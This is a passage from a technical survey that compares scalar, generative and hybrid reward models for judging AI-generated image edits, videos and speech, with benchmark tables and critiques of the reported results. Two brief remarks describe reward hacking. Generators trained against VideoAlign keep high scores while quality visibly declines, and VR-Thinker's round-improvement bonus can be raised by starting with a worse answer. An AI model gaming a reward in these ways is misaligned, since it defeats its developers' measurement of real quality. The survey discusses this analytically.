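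EditScore also worked as a reward for Flow-GRPO. The editor OmniGen2 scored 6.28 on GEdit-Bench before training and 6.68 after training with the average of four judgements from the 7B EditScore as the reward. With the untrained 7B base model as the judge, the score fell slightly from 6.28 to 6.22, and with GPT-4.1 it rose to 6.73. A version of EditScore built on the newer Qwen3-VL 8B gave the highest score, 6.89.

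*Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) tests versions of both judges built on the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B. In some of its pairs, both outputs come from the same editor, as in reinforcement learning, whereas most earlier tests paired outputs from different editors. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Judge | Following the instruction | Preserving the rest | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
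| EditReward, scalar | 55.2 | – | 63.7 |
| EditScore, generative | 50.9 | 41.6 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, prompted, no reasoning | 72.8 | 54.8 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, prompted, with reasoning | 80.7 | 50.7 | 56.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 83.2 | 60.0 | 44.6 |

EditReward leads EditScore by 4 to 5 points on the two criteria they share. The gap between their published averages is wider, at 56.0% and 49.1%, but EditReward's average leaves out preservation, the criterion on which EditScore did worst. Ties probably also lowered EditScore's results.

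Ties don't explain everything, though. Kan and colleagues ran both judges on the benchmark that Luo and colleagues had built for EditScore, and EditReward scored 78.3% to EditScore's 61.9%. The EditScore figure is for a single judgement. Combining Luo and colleagues' results for four averaged judgements in the same way gives 72.3% for the 7B model and 75.2% for the 72B one, both still below EditReward, a small scalar judge. The most likely reason is that EditReward learned from people's labels and EditScore from GPT-4.1's. Neither paper trains an editor against both judges, so it isn't known which makes the better reward.

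Newer prompted models, without training on preferences, beat both judges at checking whether an edit follows the instruction. But EditReward has the highest accuracy of any tested judge on visual quality, 19 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. A general model can reason about whether a car is red, while recognising an unnatural texture may depend more on having seen many human judgements. Reasoning made Qwen3.5-35B better at judging instruction following and visual quality but worse at noticing unwanted changes. Replacing EditScore's prompt with the benchmark's own raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 8B by about 13 points.

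### Judges that write their own criteria

The most accurate specialised judges of 2026 write criteria for each case before scoring. RubricRM reads the prompt and two images, writes a list of weighted criteria, and scores each image from 0 to 4 on every criterion. The image with the higher weighted total wins.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the judge's training examples by explaining human choices it had been given. A GRPO stage then compares the gap between the judge's scores for two images with the gap between Gemini's. If Gemini scored the first image 2 points higher on some criterion and the judge scores it 1 point higher, the judge gets a reward of 0.875 for that criterion. If the judge instead scores the second image 1 point higher, it gets only 0.06. Kan and colleagues also skip any group whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.05, so that GRPO doesn't magnify noise.

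Generative and scalar reward models have been compared as judges of image generation and editing. MMRB2, a 2025 benchmark, has a separate section for each task. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Kind | MMRB2, generation | GenAI-Bench, generation | MMRB2, editing | EditScore's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Scalar | 57.6 | 70.0 | – | – |
| HPSv2 | Scalar | 55.0 | 68.8 | – | – |
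| HPSv3 | Scalar | 60.2 | 70.9 | – | – |
| EditReward 7B | Scalar | – | – | 67.2 | 78.3 |
| EditScore 7B | Generative | – | – | 55.6 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Prompted | 66.3 | 63.3 | 64.4 | 72.0 |
| RubricRM 9B | Generative | 72.0 | 74.1 | 75.4 | 85.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Prompted | 74.4 | 73.9 | 74.9 | 81.6 |

RubricRM leads the trained judges on all four tests and beats Gemini, its teacher, on three. However, its comparison with scalar models isn't matched. Even without preference training, its base model, Qwen3.5-9B, beats HPSv3 by six points on MMRB2, which is about half of RubricRM's lead.

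The order is different on GenAI-Bench, where PickScore, a CLIP model from 2023, beats the untrained Qwen3.5-9B by almost seven points and also beats GPT-5.4 (64.2%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (65.8%). Old scalar judges remain competitive on this 2024 test but do little better than chance on MMRB2. One plausible reason is that the pictures in GenAI-Bench are closer to those the old judges were trained on.

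Kan and colleagues drew their 31,000 training examples for editing from EditReward's dataset, and RubricRM leads EditReward by seven to eight points. They don't report training a scalar layer on Qwen3.5-9B with the same pairs, which would show how much of that lead comes from writing criteria. In their ablation, most of the improvement over the base model came from imitating Gemini's criteria and scores. On MMRB2 editing, imitation raised accuracy from 64.4% to 73.8%, and GRPO added another 1.6 points.

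The judge in *Think Before You Score* also writes criteria, answers each with yes or no, and then scores a single image. A Bradley-Terry reward pushed its scores towards the two ends of the scale, the same problem that made IRPM's training collapse on text. The solution is also similar to IRPM's, but a score earns the reward only if it beats the average score of the other image in the pair by a set margin.

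Researchers are still building judges that output numbers. *$R^2$LR* (2026), from November, covers edits that copy something from a second picture. It predicts scores for four aspects of the result and uses their unweighted average as the reward. *ReasonEdit* (2026) combines a generative critic with a scalar model. The critic writes an evaluation of an edit, and the scalar model scores that evaluation for logic, accuracy and usefulness. Those scores are the critic's reward in GRPO.

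## Judging generated video

A video can be wrong even when every frame looks right. For example, a cup may change colour halfway through, or a walking man may slide over the ground. A video judge therefore has to check motion, physical plausibility and consistency over time, as well as everything an image judge checks.

A reward model has to judge a video from a sample of its frames, because frames quickly fill the model's input. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VR-Thinker*, put the figure at about 500 tokens per frame. At two frames per second, a common sampling rate, a five-second clip takes 5,000 tokens, and comparing two such clips takes 10,000.

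### Two benchmarks and the problem of ties

Research on judging generated video repeatedly uses two sets of human preferences. The video part of GenAI-Bench has about 1,900 pairs of clips, mostly from early generators. The clips last around two seconds, and each pair has one overall preference. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VideoGen-RewardBench to cover newer generators. The benchmark has 26,500 pairs of clips lasting four to six seconds, and annotators gave separate preferences for visual quality, motion quality, text alignment (how well the video matches its prompt) and overall quality.

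A judge can become outdated as generators improve. *VideoScore* (2024) describes an early judge with two versions, one that writes its scores as text and one that outputs them from a linear layer. The judge was trained mainly on early, short videos. It picked the preferred video in 71.7% of GenAI-Bench pairs but only 50.2% of VideoGen-RewardBench pairs, no better than guessing.

Annotators often can't choose between two videos, which makes accuracy figures that include ties hard to interpret. The usual method is to try every possible threshold for calling a tie and keep the best result. Random scores get 59.1% on motion quality this way, because calling every pair a tie is right that often. VisionReward, the judge that adds up yes/no answers, got 59.0%. The figures below leave out ties unless otherwise noted.

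### VideoAlign

Liu and colleagues also trained a scalar judge, which they call VideoReward and later papers often call VideoAlign. They had 12 generators make 108,000 videos from 16,000 prompts, and annotators compared 182,000 pairs on visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. The same annotators also scored each video from 1 to 5, so the team could train one model on comparisons and another on scores. The model trained on comparisons was more accurate by 2.4 points on overall preference and 7.9 on motion. Annotators who watch two clips together can see differences between them even when both have the same score.

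VideoAlign is built on the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL. Its input includes written criteria, such as an instruction to mark down a video that barely moves. Such criteria are often associated with generative judges, but VideoAlign generates no text and computes its scores with a linear layer.

Each of the three scores comes from its own special token. The tokens for visual and motion quality come before the generator's prompt in the sequence, so the prompt can't affect those scores. The token for text alignment comes after the prompt. With a single token at the end, the same video could get a different visual score when paired with a different prompt. Using separate tokens raised accuracy on motion from 72.4% to 74.7%.

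The training loss extends Bradley-Terry to ties. With $d$ for the difference between the two videos' scores and $\theta$ set to 5, the probabilities are

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(d-\log\theta),\qquad P(B\succ A)=\sigma(-d-\log\theta)$$

and the rest is the probability of a tie. Equal scores give a tie a 67% chance, and a difference of 3 reduces that to 19%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model never learns that two videos should score about the same. On the measure that includes ties, the new loss raised accuracy on visual quality from 52.3% to 60.5% and on motion from 59.4% to 64.6%. It made little difference on pairs with a clear winner.

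### VideoScore2

*VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge to write an analysis before scoring. Its dataset contains 27,168 videos from more than 20 generators. Annotators scored each video from 1 to 5 on visual quality, text alignment, and physical and common-sense consistency, with a short comment on each.

Claude Sonnet 4 expanded the comments into full rationales and proposed its own scores without seeing the human ones. The researchers kept the human score when the two differed by one point and averaged them when they differed by two. GPT-5 mini then edited the rationale to fit the final score, for instance by changing "slight blur" to "noticeable blur". In the 4,951 videos for which He et al. give figures, about two-thirds of the final scores were one point away from the score Claude had proposed, though they describe such mismatches as occasional. The judge was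 therefore trained on many rationales that GPT-5 mini had edited to fit a different score.

The judge is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model trained to imitate these rationales and then trained further with GRPO. The GRPO reward is 1 if all three scores are exactly right, drops for each score that is off by one, and is 0 if any score is off by two or more.

To get finer scores than whole numbers, He and colleagues multiply the most probable score by its probability. This is an odd choice, because if the judge gives 5 a 60% chance and 4 a 40% chance, the result is 3.0, the same as if it gave 3 a 100% chance. An average weighted by probability would be 4.6.

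The most useful experiment in *VideoScore2* compares imitation training with and without the rationales. The results are percentages, and the pairwise tests include ties.

| Test | Task | Without rationales | With rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore2's own test | Score one video | 32.2 | 39.8 |
| MJ-Bench-Video | Score one video | 59.1 | 66.9 |
| VideoPhy2 | Score one video | 21.8 | 30.0 |
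| VideoGen-RewardBench | Choose between two | 54.7 | 50.8 |
| T2VQA-DB | Choose between two | 58.6 | 52.4 |

Rationales helped the judge score single videos correctly but made it worse at telling which of two videos was better. A likely reason is that after writing a reasoning trace, the judge puts nearly all its probability on one score, so two videos of somewhat different quality can get the same score. Reinforcement learning depends mainly on knowing which output is better, so the weaker comparisons matter more there than the improved single-video scores.

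The final VideoScore2 model scored 51.5% on VideoGen-RewardBench, while VideoAlign scored 59.7%. Even DeQA-Score and Q-Insight, which judge still images and rated the videos' frames, beat VideoScore2 with about 54%. This suggests that a judge can score fairly well on the benchmark without assessing motion.

### DeScore

*Think, then Score* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeScore, a hybrid reward model that combines the two approaches and is built on Qwen3-VL 8B. The researchers come from institutions including the University of Science and Technology of China and the video company Kuaishou, which also took part in VideoAlign. DeScore reads one video and its prompt and writes an analysis that describes what the prompt should produce and what the video shows, and rates the match on subject, movement, camera, setting and style. The system then appends a learned query token, and a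 scoring layer turns that token's hidden state into a number. Because the token comes last, its hidden state can include information from the video as well as the analysis.

The training data consists of 22,000 human comparisons. In the first stage, the model reads analyses written in advance by the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B and learns to score the videos with the Bradley-Terry loss. The researchers randomly remove the analysis from some examples, so the scoring layer has to judge those from the video alone. This discourages it from repeating the analysis's conclusions.

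In the second stage, DeScore writes its own analyses, eight for each video, and trains on two objectives at once:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}+0.005\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$$

GRPO rewards an analysis for correct format, correct ratings on the five aspects, and length. The Bradley-Terry term compares the scores given after analyses of the preferred video with those given after analyses of the other video. The length reward rises until an analysis reaches 2,000 tokens and then stays at its maximum, although Wang and colleagues say it discourages excessive verbosity.

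### Three objections to generative scoring

The case for DeScore rests on three objections to judges that write their scores as text. One is that cross-entropy ignores the order of the numbers. Suppose the right score is 5 and the judge gives it a 20% probability. The loss is 1.61 whether the other 80% is on 4 or on 1, even though the judge's average score would be 4.2 in the first case and 1.8 in the second. GRPO can have the same fault, since it makes a bad score less likely without indicating whether a better one is higher or lower.

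This is a fair criticism of training on score tokens, but a developer can fix it without adding a scoring layer. VideoScore2's GRPO reward already gives partial credit for a score close to the correct one. A developer can also apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the average score computed from the token probabilities. The criticism doesn't apply to pairwise judges, because "A" and "B" have no numerical order.

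Wang and colleagues also object that one reward covers both the reasoning and the score. If a judge describes a video accurately but then gives the wrong score, GRPO discourages the description too. DeScore avoids this by training the score separately, though all the tokens in the reasoning still share one reward.

The last objection is that GRPO's gradients are noisy, especially for long texts. In simplified form, the gradient from one text of $T$ tokens is the advantage multiplied by a sum over the tokens:

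$$\hat g\;\propto\;\hat A\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log\pi(o_t\mid o_{<t})$$

Each term has an average of zero given the tokens before it, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. Wang and colleagues conclude that the variance grows at least in proportion to $T$. Their proof treats the advantage as independent of the sum. If that were exactly true, the average gradient would be zero and GRPO couldn't learn. The proof also leaves out the division by text length in their GRPO loss, which shrinks both the noise and the signal.

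The training curves are better evidence. They show accuracy rising smoothly with the Bradley-Terry loss and fluctuating with GRPO. DeScore still uses GRPO to train its analyses, so it mostly shields the score from this noise rather than removing it.

### The matched comparison

To compare the three designs, Wang and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative version on the same 8-billion-parameter base model. The table gives accuracies in per cent, including those of partly trained versions of DeScore. The in-domain test has 1,469 pairs.

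| Version | In-domain | GenAI-Bench | VideoGen-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, no analysis | 58.8 | 58.5 | 58.9 |
| Generative | 68.3 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| DeScore, first stage without masking | 61.5 | 63.6 | 65.4 |
| DeScore, first stage | 65.6 | 68.5 | 67.2 |
| DeScore, both stages without Bradley-Terry in the second | 69.1 | 75.4 | 64.8 |
| DeScore, both stages | 73.4 | 76.5 | 76.8 |

The hybrid scores 5 to 7 points higher than the generative version on every test. The two differ in more than the scoring layer. The generative version takes both videos as input together, was trained to imitate analyses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had additional data for GRPO. Extra data and direct comparison would normally help a judge, so they probably don't explain the generative version's lower scores.

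The 14.6-point gap between the scalar version and DeScore on the in-domain test is harder to interpret because DeScore had a second stage of training, which used Gemini's ratings of the five aspects, while the scalar version had only the first. Comparing the scalar version with DeScore after its first stage is fairer, since both had the same pairs and settings. The analysis added 2.7 points on the in-domain test and 6.5 on VideoGen-RewardBench, and random masking added another 4.1 and 1.8.

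DeScore's second stage needs the Bradley-Terry loss as well as GRPO. Without that loss, accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench fell below its first-stage level, because GRPO changed the hidden states that the scoring layer uses and nothing kept the scores in line with human preferences.

### How much of this is data?

The results for published models differ from those of the matched comparison. Wang and colleagues tested models on VideoGen-RewardBench's text-alignment labels, where VideoAlign scored 72.2%, higher than any published generative model in their table and slightly higher than their own generative version. They give 58.2% as the best result for a generative baseline, but their table lists VisionReward, which scored 61.1%, as generative. The 58.2% figure would be right only if VisionReward counts as a scalar model, as some researchers argue.

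VideoAlign also does much better than the scalar version in the ablation, 72.2% against 58.9%, with a quarter as many parameters but eight times as many training pairs. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising as they added data, so the larger training set probably explains a good part of the gap.

However, the scalar model with more pairs also got more training. Both scalar models made two passes over their data with the same learning rate and batch size, or about 1,400 updates on the small dataset and more than 10,000 on the large one. The model trained on the small dataset may therefore have had too little training as well as too little data. More passes over the same 22,000 pairs would separate the two explanations, and training DeScore on VideoAlign's 182,000 pairs would show whether written analysis still helps when data is plentiful.

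The kind of training data matters too. The same team wrote the annotation guidelines for VideoAlign's training set and for VideoGen-RewardBench, and both include videos from several of the same generators. VideoAlign had therefore learned the benchmark annotators' standards, while most of the generative reward models had learned from other data. DeScore's training videos also come from generators that VideoAlign's developers used.

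VR-Thinker, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, offers a partial check because its training data includes VideoAlign's 182,000 pairs. It scored 80.5% on the benchmark's overall preferences, compared with 73.8% for VideoAlign. But the older generative judges did far better in the same table than in the DeScore paper.

| Judge | VideoGen-RewardBench, overall (VR-Thinker's table) | VideoGen-RewardBench, text alignment (DeScore's table) | GenAI-Bench (VR-Thinker's table) | GenAI-Bench (DeScore's table) |
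|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoAlign | 73.8 | 72.2 | 73.1 | 72.8 |
| VisionReward | 68.4 | 61.1 | 72.7 | 72.4 |
| UnifiedReward | 78.6 | 56.4 | 76.8 | 68.6 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 79.1 | 58.2 | 80.4 | 70.9 |

UnifiedReward and its reasoning version beat VideoAlign in one paper and lose to it badly in the other. The two papers used different labels on VideoGen-RewardBench, but GenAI-Bench has only one overall preference per pair. Even there, the UnifiedReward models' results differ by 8 to 10 points between the papers, while VideoAlign's are almost identical. The difference must come from how the researchers ran the judges. The claim that a scalar model beats all published generative ones therefore depends heavily on the set-up.

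VR-Thinker's lead in the table is limited evidence that reasoning improves judging. UnifiedReward scored 78.6%, only 1.9 points less, without writing a long analysis. Most of VR-Thinker's lead over VideoAlign could come from its larger base model or other differences between the judges.

### Looking again

VR-Thinker can request more frames while judging a video. It starts with eight from each input, writes a first analysis and a provisional answer, and then requests particular frames if the evidence is unclear. An ordinary reasoning judge has only the frames it was given, and may lose or invent details as it writes.

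Requested frames stay in the input for a fixed number of rounds, and the judge writes a short summary of them before they disappear. With $N_{\text{in}}$ initial frames, $N_{\text{ex}}$ frames per request, a memory of $p$ rounds and $V$ tokens per frame, the input takes up about

$$(N_{\text{in}}+pN_{\text{ex}})\,V$$

tokens. For example, with eight initial frames, four per request and a memory of two rounds, the total is 8,000 tokens, however many rounds the judge takes. This bounds the size of the input at any moment, though every extra round still adds computation.

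Training begins with 1,200 examples from GPT-4o. The judge then writes its own analyses, and the researchers keep only those that get the overall preference and all three separate qualities right. Each of these four verdicts has three options (first video, second video or tie), so a random guess passes the filter once in 81 attempts, compared with once in three if only the overall verdict counted. The filter therefore removes many of the analyses that are right by luck, which are a problem when judges are trained on a single verdict.

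GRPO follows, with a bonus for improving the answer between rounds. If $r_i$ is the accuracy of the answer in round $i$ and $t$ is the last round, the bonus is

$$k\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}(r_{i+1}-r_i)=k(r_t-r_1)$$

The intermediate rounds cancel out, so a judge can raise its bonus by starting with a worse answer. A judge that begins wrong and ends right earns more than one that is right throughout. The bonus still seems useful, since removing it lowered accuracy in the ablation, but it would be worth checking whether first answers got worse during training.

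Choosing its own frames makes VR-Thinker more accurate. When Wang and colleagues replaced those frames with random ones from the same video, its accuracy dropped clearly. On the longest tenth of VideoGen-RewardBench's videos, VR-Thinker scored 79.6%, 0.9 points below its result on the whole benchmark, while UnifiedReward fell by 6.4 points to 72.2%.

"Long" here still means a few seconds, so a developer could instead give the judge more frames at the start. Liu and colleagues found that more frames and higher resolution generally improved their scalar model. VR-Thinker's experiments don't include a scalar judge given more frames, which would be the natural comparison for clips of this length. Choosing frames should matter much more for videos lasting minutes.

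### Criteria written for each prompt

In *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a judge model writes its scoring criteria before it receives the video, so it can't make them lenient to suit a poor video. It reads the generator's prompt and the quality to be judged, such as lighting or action, and writes weighted criteria with tips for applying them. It then scores the video on each criterion from 1 to 5, taking the average of the five possible scores, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. The final score is the weighted sum of these averages.

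The method is meant to fix what Tang and colleagues call scalar drift, in which a judge's scores bunch together or shift with the wording of the request. They tested the method's two parts on 240 pairs, using Qwen2.5-VL 7B without further training.

| Criteria | How the score is read | Spread of scores (standard deviation) | Pairs with different scores | Accuracy on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
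| None | Written number | 0.20 | 58 | 93.1% |
| None | Token probabilities | 0.26 | 239 | 79.5% |
| Written in advance | Written number | 0.28 | 76 | 73.7% |
| Written in advance | Token probabilities | 0.47 | 240 | 75.4% |

Reading the probabilities eliminated almost all the ties. Adding criteria spread the scores further, but the judge then ranked slightly fewer pairs correctly. The drop is within sampling error for 240 pairs, but it shows that a wider spread isn't in itself an improvement.

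Criteria were more useful after training. RewardVerse learned from 480 pairs, 30 for each of 16 qualities, starting from example criteria that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for those pairs. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.53 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 for the same base model trained on the same pairs without criteria. This is one of the few video experiments that isolate the effect of criteria fairly well, although Gemini's examples also brought in outside knowledge.

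On VideoGen-RewardBench, RewardVerse scored 62.3% for text alignment and 66.0% for visual quality, compared with VideoAlign's 72.2% and 75.6%. VideoAlign's training data is closely related to the benchmark, and Tang and colleagues therefore treat it as an "oracle upper bound", but it can't be one because DeScore scored 76.8% on the same text-alignment labels. Tang and colleagues also report that RewardVerse leads the next-best model, VisionReward, by 7 points in visual quality, but in their table VideoScore2 is ahead of VisionReward and only 3 points behind RewardVerse.

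### Training generators with these judges

Tang and colleagues also compared RewardVerse and VideoAlign directly as rewards. They trained the generator Wan 2.2 with GRPO to improve visual quality and measured the results with VBench, an automatic benchmark. Such direct comparisons are rare. ByteDance's video experiments with RewardDance, for example, had no scalar judge.

| Reward | Image quality | Overall quality | Match with the prompt |
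|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.640 | 0.808 | 0.428 |
| VideoAlign | 0.648 | 0.804 | 0.392 |
| RewardVerse | 0.653 | 0.809 | 0.446 |

Image quality differed only slightly, but prompt matching differed more, getting worse with VideoAlign and slightly better with RewardVerse. This may be because VideoAlign's visual score comes from a token that can't attend to the prompt, so training on that score alone doesn't reward a generator for following the prompt. RewardVerse uses the prompt when it writes criteria, even for visual quality.

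Liu and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they used a version of their reward to steer a generator while it was producing videos. The steered videos beat the originals on text alignment only 27% of the time when all the weight was on visual and motion quality, compared with 70% when it was all on text alignment. Developers using VideoAlign should therefore normally reward all three scores together, and a comparison that did so would be fairer to VideoAlign.

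A policy can still hack the scalar judge when it's trained on all three scores. Liu and colleagues warn that VideoAlign's scores can stay high after people see a marked decline in quality. They attribute this to the reward being differentiable, but policies have also hacked judges when trained with GRPO, which uses no gradients from the judge.

Training with DeScore as the reward improved a smaller Wan model on all five VBench measures that DeScore's developers report. Aesthetic quality, for example, rose from 0.547 to 0.645 with GRPO. DeScore was trained to judge how well a video matches its prompt, but none of the five measures tests this directly. The experiment also doesn't compare DeScore with any other judge.

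### Motion and physics

The evidence for reasoning is weakest on the qualities that distinguish video from images. DeScore was trained on labels for text alignment and, according to its paper, may miss implausible motion and visual artefacts. VideoScore2 does score physical consistency, but it gave exactly the right score only slightly more often than VideoScore v1.1, an updated version of the original VideoScore (39.1% against 38.9%). It led the same model by about 9 points on visual quality and text alignment.

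A judge can easily put into words that a video shows a dog when the prompt asked for a cat. It can notice that the dog's weight shifts oddly as it runs only if its encoder captured the movement, because reasoning can't recover what the encoder or the frame sampling left out. RewardVerse gives some reason for optimism, since its correlation with human ratings of action was 0.57, compared with 0.39 for the best of the other judges. However, action was one of the qualities it was trained on.

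*ReWorld* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a scalar reward model on ratings from a generative one. GPT-4o rated videos of robots on physical realism, plausible movement, task completion and visual quality. *ReWorld* turns these ratings into about 235,000 preference pairs and uses them to train a scalar model with one output for each criterion. The output for physical realism uses early layers of the video network, which preserve fine detail such as a hand passing through a cup. The output for task completion uses late layers, which carry more of the meaning, such as whether the robot picked up the right cup.

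Peng and colleagues chose not to use GPT-4o directly as the reward because running it on every generated video would be expensive and its ratings could vary with the wording and format of the request. The scalar judge is fast and stays fixed throughout training. But it learned physics from GPT-4o's assessments of the videos, so when GPT-4o misses an error, such as an object moving before the robot touches it, the scalar judge has no label to learn that error from.

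## Judging generated speech and other audio

Speech researchers usually measure quality by asking listeners to rate recordings from 1 to 5 and averaging the answers. Listening tests are slow and expensive, so researchers also train models to predict this average, the mean opinion score, from the audio alone. NISQA does this with a convolutional network, and UTMOSv2 combines spectrogram features with features from a network that learned from unlabelled speech. Both are scalar models, but they learn from ratings of single clips instead of pairs. With $\bar m$ for the listeners' average, a typical loss is

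$$\mathcal{L}=\big(r(y)-\bar m\big)^2$$

A predicted score of 3.2 therefore means something by itself, unlike a Bradley-Terry score. But that meaning comes from one listening test, with its own voices and listeners, and predictors often do badly on other tests. *AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested two predictors on pairs of clips. On synthetic English speech, UTMOS (the predecessor of UTMOSv2) picked the better clip 77.5% of the time and MOSANET+ 85.0%. On synthetic Thai speech, their accuracy fell to 53.5% and 62.5%. GPT-4o, prompted with four examples, scored 71.0% on the English and 64.0% on the Thai. With about 200 pairs per test, its lead over MOSANET+ on Thai is too small to be reliable. The Thai ratings also measured accuracy of pronunciation, so both the language and the criterion were new to the predictors.

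Opinion-score predictors also do poorly on speech from newer synthesizers. *SpeechJudge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 1,000 pairs of clips from six recent systems, using only pairs where all the annotators agreed which clip was more natural. UTMOS picked that clip 53.7% of the time, and the best of the other predictors picked it 60.8% of the time.

Naturalness is hard to judge partly because it covers several qualities, such as intonation, pacing, and whether the emotion suits the words. One clip may average 3 because the voice is flat and another because it is overacted, so a regressor gets the same label for opposite faults. Listeners also disagree with each other, and two SpeechJudge annotators chosen at random gave the same answer on only 69.0% of pairs, even after the researchers removed ties.

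### GSRM's written evidence

*GSRM* (Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a generative judge from Meta and MIT that lists evidence about a voice before rating it. An in-house synthesizer produced 6,579 dialogues between a user and an assistant, averaging 49 seconds, and about seven people rated each one. They scored overall human-likeness and six aspects of the speech, including intonation, pacing and mispronunciation. The researchers trained the judge on 4,579 dialogues and kept 1,000 for an in-domain test. They also ran an out-of-distribution test on 490 dialogues from a different system, a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time.

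They built the training text in three steps:

1. Software aligned each recording with its transcript, cut out the vowels, and measured the level, variation and slope of their pitch, the level and variation of their loudness, and their duration. Vowels carry most of a sentence's melody and rhythm. The software then turned each measurement into a label from "very low" to "very high".
2. GPT-4o read the transcript and these labels, without hearing the audio, and wrote an evidence log for each utterance. The log gave the likely context, any fillers such as "uh", the strengths of the delivery and its possible faults.
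3. GPT-4o then received the human ratings and wrote an overall judgement explaining how the evidence supported them.

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts audio, learned to produce all this text from the recording alone. When GSRM judges a new clip, no software measures the vowels, so "high pitch variation" in its log is the model's prediction. To rely on the log, a developer would have to measure the clip with software and compare the results with what the log says.

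The researchers averaged GSRM's ratings over 16 samples. The table shows the correlation between these averages and the listeners' average, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, and the mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Judge | Correlation, in-domain | Squared error, in-domain | Correlation, other system | Squared error, other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NISQA, mean score | −0.174 | 1.079 | 0.164 | 1.197 |
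| UTMOSv2, mean score | −0.191 | 0.987 | 0.196 | 0.442 |
| Regressor built on WavLLM | 0.331 | 0.242 | 0.222 | 0.275 |
| Regressor built on AES | 0.384 | 0.228 | 0.236 | 0.265 |
| Direct score, no reasoning | 0.215 | 0.433 | 0.252 | 0.357 |
| GSRM | 0.401 | 0.332 | 0.465 | 0.230 |

GSRM's in-domain correlation is only 0.017 higher than the AES regressor's, well within sampling error for 1,000 dialogues, and its squared error is clearly worse. This can happen because correlation ignores a constant offset. If a judge rated every dialogue half a point too high, its correlation would stay the same, but its squared error would rise by 0.25. On the other system's speech, GSRM is better on both measures, and its correlation is almost double the regressor's.

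Shen and colleagues trained the WavLLM and AES regressors on the same dialogues as GSRM, but the regressors' base models differ from GSRM's. The direct-score judge is the closest match, since it shares GSRM's base model and training dialogues and gives the same kinds of ratings without reasoning. It is also a generative judge because it writes its ratings as text, although Shen and colleagues label it regression-based in one table. Comparing it with GSRM therefore tests the effect of reasoning and leaves open how well a scalar layer on Qwen2.5-Omni would have done. Averaging over several samples may also explain some of GSRM's lead, since its correlation rose with the number of samples, mostly between one and four.

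The paper describes GSRM as reaching human-level performance, but the human figure needs care. The researchers split each dialogue's raters into two groups, and the groups' averages correlated at 0.532 on the other system's speech. They treat this as an upper bound for a judge. But GSRM's 0.465 is a correlation with the average of all the raters, which is less noisy than the average of half of them. If raters' errors are independent, a perfect judge would reach

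$$\sqrt{\frac{2(0.532)}{1+0.532}}\approx 0.83$$

against the full average. By the same reasoning, GSRM's correlation with half the raters would be about 0.41, and that is the number to set beside 0.532.

Removing the evidence log from training lowered the correlation on the other system's speech by about 0.08, which would still leave it well above the direct-score judge's 0.252. Removing only the pitch measurements lowered it by more than 0.12. Oddly, a log without pitch lowered the correlation more than having no log, but with 490 dialogues a difference of 0.04 could be chance. Loudness mattered least of the three kinds of measurement.

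Two of the paper's sample outputs show that GSRM's reasons can be a poor match for its overall rating. In a dialogue about a rescued puppy, GSRM rated intonation 4 out of 5, fillers 5 and pacing 3, found no mispronunciation, and rated human-likeness 2. In a dialogue about capital cities and numbers, it rated every aspect the same or lower than in the first and reported a mispronunciation, yet rated human-likeness 3. Both overall ratings matched the listeners', so the written ratings leave out whatever made the second voice sound more human. GPT-4o wrote the training judgements to fit ratings it already had, so GSRM may have learned to supply a plausible explanation for any rating.

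The most encouraging result comes from using GSRM as a reward in reinforcement learning. An in-house speech model answered 9,200 spoken prompts, and GSRM rated its voice and, using a transcript, its content. A fixed rule combined the ratings into one reward. Five people per sample then compared the trained model with the version before this training. The trained model won 82% of the comparisons on naturalness and lost 12%, and it won 60% and lost 10% on pacing. Human ratings make this better evidence than most of the reinforcement learning results on text, where another model usually did the grading. The result doesn't show that GSRM is a better reward than a regressor, because the trained model was compared only with its own starting point.

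### What prompted judges miss in sound

Shen and colleagues also tried general models as judges. Given five rated examples and then the speech itself, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced scores that correlated with listeners' ratings at −0.050 in-domain and 0.140 on the other system. GPT-4o did better with only the written vowel measurements, reaching 0.100 and 0.277. The weakness seems to lie more in processing the audio than in reasoning.

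*AudioJudge* supports the same conclusion. With a simple prompt, the audio version of GPT-4o scored 46.0% when asked whether two pronunciations of a word matched, and 46.9% when asked which of two clips was faster. Guessing would score 50% on each task, and people scored 69.5% and 77.8%, respectively. On speaking rate, the model chose the second clip in both orders for 49.2% of pairs.

Joining the two clips into one recording raised accuracy on pronunciation to 66.0%. The set-up with the best average also added four worked examples to the audio, but its accuracy on speaking rate was only 55.3%. Ranking whole systems is much easier, because errors on single clips partly cancel out. A vote among three differently prompted copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 13 voice assistants almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

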